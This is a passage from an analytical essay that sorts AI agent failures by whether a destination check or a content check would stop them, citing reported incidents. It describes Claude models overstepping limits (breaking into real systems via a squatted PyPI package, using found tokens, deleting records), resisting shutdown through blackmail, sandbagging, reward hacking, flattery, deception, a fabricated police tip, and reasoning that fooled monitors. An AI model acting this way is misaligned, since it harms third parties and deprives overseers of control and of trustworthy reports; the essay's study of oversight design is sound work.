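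The answers give four groups. Let A be the set of routes the principal meant to permit and K the set of acceptable content. A harmful action (r, c) then falls into one of four cells, which give the check that would have stopped it:

| | Acceptable content (c ∈ K) | Unacceptable content (c ∉ K) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted route (r ∈ A) | Neither | Content check only |
| Forbidden route (r ∉ A) | Destination check only | Either |

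The accurate summary sent to a stranger is a routing failure, and the wrong account number sent to John Doe is a content failure. A forged invoice sent to a stranger fails both checks, so either one would catch it. The debugging report that contained an application's credentials passes both, because the user wanted the teammate to receive a report and the same credentials would have been acceptable in a message to the company's password manager. The harm came only from sending those credentials to that teammate, which is why AGAC combines the data and its recipient in a single effect.

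Which side a failure falls on depends on what the principal meant to permit, but software can enforce only limits that someone has written down. A working destination check can therefore let a routing failure through if nobody recorded the limit that the action broke.

### Eleven failures

| Failure | Would a destination check work? | Would a content check work? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the task's scope | Yes | No | Routing |
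| Working around a restriction | Yes | No | Routing |
| Acquiring access | Yes | No | Routing |
| Deception | No | Yes | Content |
| Flattery of the user | No | Yes | Content |
| Omission | No | If the gap is in a message | Content or neither |
| Deliberate underperformance | No | In ordinary work, but not in a capability test | Content or neither |
| Sabotage inside code | If the damage needs a forbidden connection | Yes | Content or either |
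| Reward hacking | If the agent alters the test or the score | Yes | Content or either |
| Wrong goal pursued within permissions | No | No | Neither |
| Harmful instructions from the principal | No | If the content is itself harmful | Content or neither |

Acquiring access counts as a routing failure only if the route includes the credentials that a call uses. An agent might find a password in a file and use it on a server it already had permission to contact, and a check on the server's address would allow the call. PACT avoids this by giving credentials their own role.

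Deceptive and flattering messages usually go to the intended person, so only their content is at fault. Flattery is probably harder to catch, because someone can compare a lie with the facts, but an agent can flatter the author of a weak business plan by listing the plan's real strengths. Catching that would require working out what a candid adviser would have said.

In case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. The mislabeling and the coaching look like content failures, as does Claude's threat to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor canceled its shutdown. Altering a record is a content failure if the agent had permission to edit it; otherwise, a check on either the action's destination or its content would have worked.

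A content check can reject a report that omits a failed test, but it has nothing to examine when an agent never warns anyone, because the agent has taken no action. An overseer can turn some of these silent failures into content failures by requiring a report on every run, because a missing warning is then an omission from the report.

Which side deliberate underperformance falls on depends on what the work is for. If an agent reports three security flaws in a program and ignores seven others it could have found, a perfect content check would reject the review as incomplete. But if a developer tests whether a model can write dangerous malware and the model fails on purpose, the grader, which serves as the content check, correctly marks every answer wrong. The harm comes from the developer's conclusion that the model lacks the ability, and no check on individual answers would prevent that.

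Sabotage inside code is a content failure when the damage happens where the code is supposed to run, as with a subtle error in a dosage calculation. A backdoor that sends data to an attacker also needs a connection, which a sandbox could block. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report separates sabotage from flattery and hardcoding test cases because the report focuses on actions that could contribute to later catastrophes. This section sorts failures by which check would help rather than by severity, so all three are mainly content failures.

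Reward hacking can also fall on either side. An agent that writes code to fit a faulty test submits bad content to the right place, so someone has to judge the code to catch it. If the agent edits the test instead, a rule against writing to the test files would stop it without anyone having to judge the edit. Neither judging the content nor restricting where the agent writes would identify a model that behaves well only where it expects its grader to reward good behavior.

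An agent with a wrong goal can pass both checks for a long time. Suppose an agent books repairs for a fleet of delivery vans and may use any free slot at the company's garages. The company wants fewer breakdowns, but the agent has learned to avoid canceled appointments, so it keeps postponing urgent repairs to quieter days. Every booking goes to an approved garage and every confirmation is accurate. Restricting the agent to fewer slots would help only if someone else worked out the right slot for each van, which was the agent's job. The company is more likely to find the problem by counting breakdowns.

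The last row differs because a destination check enforces the principal's wishes, and here those wishes are the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse can begin with a system working as intended. A content check would block a request to write a phishing email, but not a finance manager's instruction to move the company's savings to an account the manager controls, if the transfer form is accurate. The company can prevent that theft by setting its own limits on transfers. The company is then the principal, and the theft counts as a routing failure.

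### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve secret data from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack.

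In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name was unclaimed on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The model opened a PyPI account with a disposable email address and published malicious code under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter the company's live database.

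This was a routing failure, even though the content was malware. The exercise called for malicious code, so the same package might have been a correct solution inside the simulation. A content check strict enough to block the package would also have blocked the exercise.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as simulated. It once wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", then concluded one step later that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic showed the tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

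A block on outside connections doesn't depend on the model's own account of its actions, which was unreliable in this incident. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if the question said that operators would not read the answer. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

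Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A check that compared only names would have approved this attack, so the allowed set needed to include network addresses.

The other two incidents suggest that an agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In one, an internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, broke into neighboring systems, and stopped when it recognized a real company. Its stopping was partly luck, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point. But when Anthropic gave it a command for ending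 a broken task without penalty, it used the command within four turns of losing its target in every replay. In the other incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic's September assessment also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. The incidents fall on the same side under both explanations. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four, and isolation works whatever the model believed.

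Some tasks need the internet, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. A perfect destination check would also have stopped these actions, but a real one would have needed a list of the sites and accounts the exercise allowed.

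### Workarounds and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Most were examples of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of several:

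- Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's server. It found a flaw in a script there and used it to run its own commands.
- Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.
- Mythos 5 also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

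These are routing failures, because the harm didn't depend on anything Claude wrote. The models had legitimate reasons to visit these sites, so a list of approved domains might have allowed every request. A useful check would also have had to cover the operation and the token.

Claude also used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. These services replace a web address with a short one that redirects to it. A destination check has to follow such redirects, as INTENTFLOW does.

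The police tip is harder to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it filled in the police department's tip form, leaving the name and contact fields empty. It claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

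Anthropic lists the tip among the forms that Claude should not have submitted, so a destination check that enforced the company's intentions would have stopped it. A content check would also have stopped it, because the statement was false regardless of where Claude sent it. That puts the tip in the "either" group. If the destination check enforced only the written instructions, it would have let the tip through, and the tip would count purely as a content failure.

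The check on destinations would have been much easier to build than the other remedy. Software can hold back every form on a live website until a person approves it, but it can't easily tell whether somebody really saw a suspect. An instruction to the model may not be enough, because Fortune also reports a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

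Claude sent the police a fabricated statement about a killing, though Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example text and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, more than ten weeks later, so a review of old transcripts would have been too late if investigators had acted on the tip.

### Wrong answers and overstated results

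Some failures involve no forbidden destination. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the registration deadline and gets the date from the previous election.

A destination check would not have stopped the chatbot from giving the wrong registration deadline, because the answer went only to the person who asked. A content check is feasible here, because a registration deadline has a fixed form and election offices publish the correct date. The error may well come from old information rather than a wrong goal, but the harm to a voter who misses the deadline is the same.

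Suppose a company asks an agent to develop a better way of training models. The agent's method brings almost no improvement, but the agent calls the project a success in its write-up. It had permission to run experiments and describe them, so the problem lies entirely in the description. Someone with the measurements could check the claims against them, but a manager who received only the write-up might approve more spending on the method.

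Anthropic's September assessment mentions another failure that could easily happen within an agent's permissions. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 rationalized taking part in price-fixing, although it had previously called the practice unethical. If an agent is allowed to set prices and write to other companies, its messages to a competitor go to a permitted destination, so someone would have to read them to find a price-fixing agreement.

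### What the searches could find

A handful of disclosed incidents can't show how common each group of failures is. In its largest search, Anthropic filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up no further incidents as serious as the four break-ins. A search like this is good at finding routing failures, but it would miss a flattering answer or a review that left out a serious flaw.

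The rates also vary widely with the setup. The first three incidents that Anthropic found involved six runs out of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one in 23,500, compared with roughly one in five for the UK institute's exercise. The two counts used different standards of severity, and Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, so neither is a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use. No rate is available for the October cases, because Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

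### Authorization or good judgment

These cases bear on a dispute about what should keep agents safe. Wei and Xiong, who designed AGAC, claim that "authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI", meaning that limits set outside the model should determine what an agent can do. They regard prompt injection as an attack on the information that an access decision depends on. On this view, the remedy is to change how access is decided, not to make models harder to fool.

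In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity company NyxLab, reasons in a similar way. He expects more such incidents and sees the task increasingly as deciding what authority an AI has and which of its actions need approval.

Anthropic accepts that isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but says Claude should still behave appropriately when other protections fail. That requires a model to judge its situation well, as does handling requests like the refund in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example.

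One of Anthropic's experiments supports Wei and Xiong's claim. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's transcript from points near its harmful actions, after inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model followed the reminder much less often once it had taken a few more steps.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
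| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Software that checked every call against a list of permitted systems would apply the same rule after three turns or three hundred.

However, the isolation of these exercises was itself a limit outside the model, and it failed. Harm then depended on what the model did next. If f is the chance that the outside limit fails and m is the chance that the model does harm once it has failed, the overall chance of harm is

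f × m

In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Suppose isolation fails in one exercise out of 100. The table shows the chance of harm in each exercise, and how it changes if isolation becomes ten times as reliable.

| Chance that isolation fails | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
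|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

In this example, better isolation helps more than the newer models do, and the two effects multiply. The simulated rates may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated. For a content failure, f is 1 because no limit on destinations applies, so the result depends entirely on the model's behavior unless someone checks the content.

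Someone also has to write the external limits. Nobody had listed the systems in scope before the break-ins, and the rules behind the police tip didn't mention forms. The kind of grant Wei and Xiong propose would have required someone to state the permitted effects in advance. That would have been straightforward for a security exercise with one target machine. For an agent that invents tasks on random web pages, the list would have to be either very short or very loose, and a loose list would again leave decisions to the model's judgment.

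Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. About 41% of them exposed tools without any authentication. This strengthens the case for building the authorization layer, but it also means that agents will often work where only their own judgment prevents misuse.

Wei and Xiong's claim fits the break-ins and the workarounds well. It doesn't fit the wrong deadline, the overstated write-up or the price-fixing, because every destination in those cases could be permitted. It only partly fits an agent that pursues a wrong goal within its permissions, because those permissions limit the damage but don't correct the goal.

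Anthropic's response to the October cases combines the two approaches. It has built software that blocked all the described cases in tests, and has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. It is also changing how it trains Claude, while acknowledging that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient. Cutting off internet access is a sensible precaution against more break-ins, but doing the same to a chatbot could lead it to give more wrong deadlines, because it could no longer look up the current ones.
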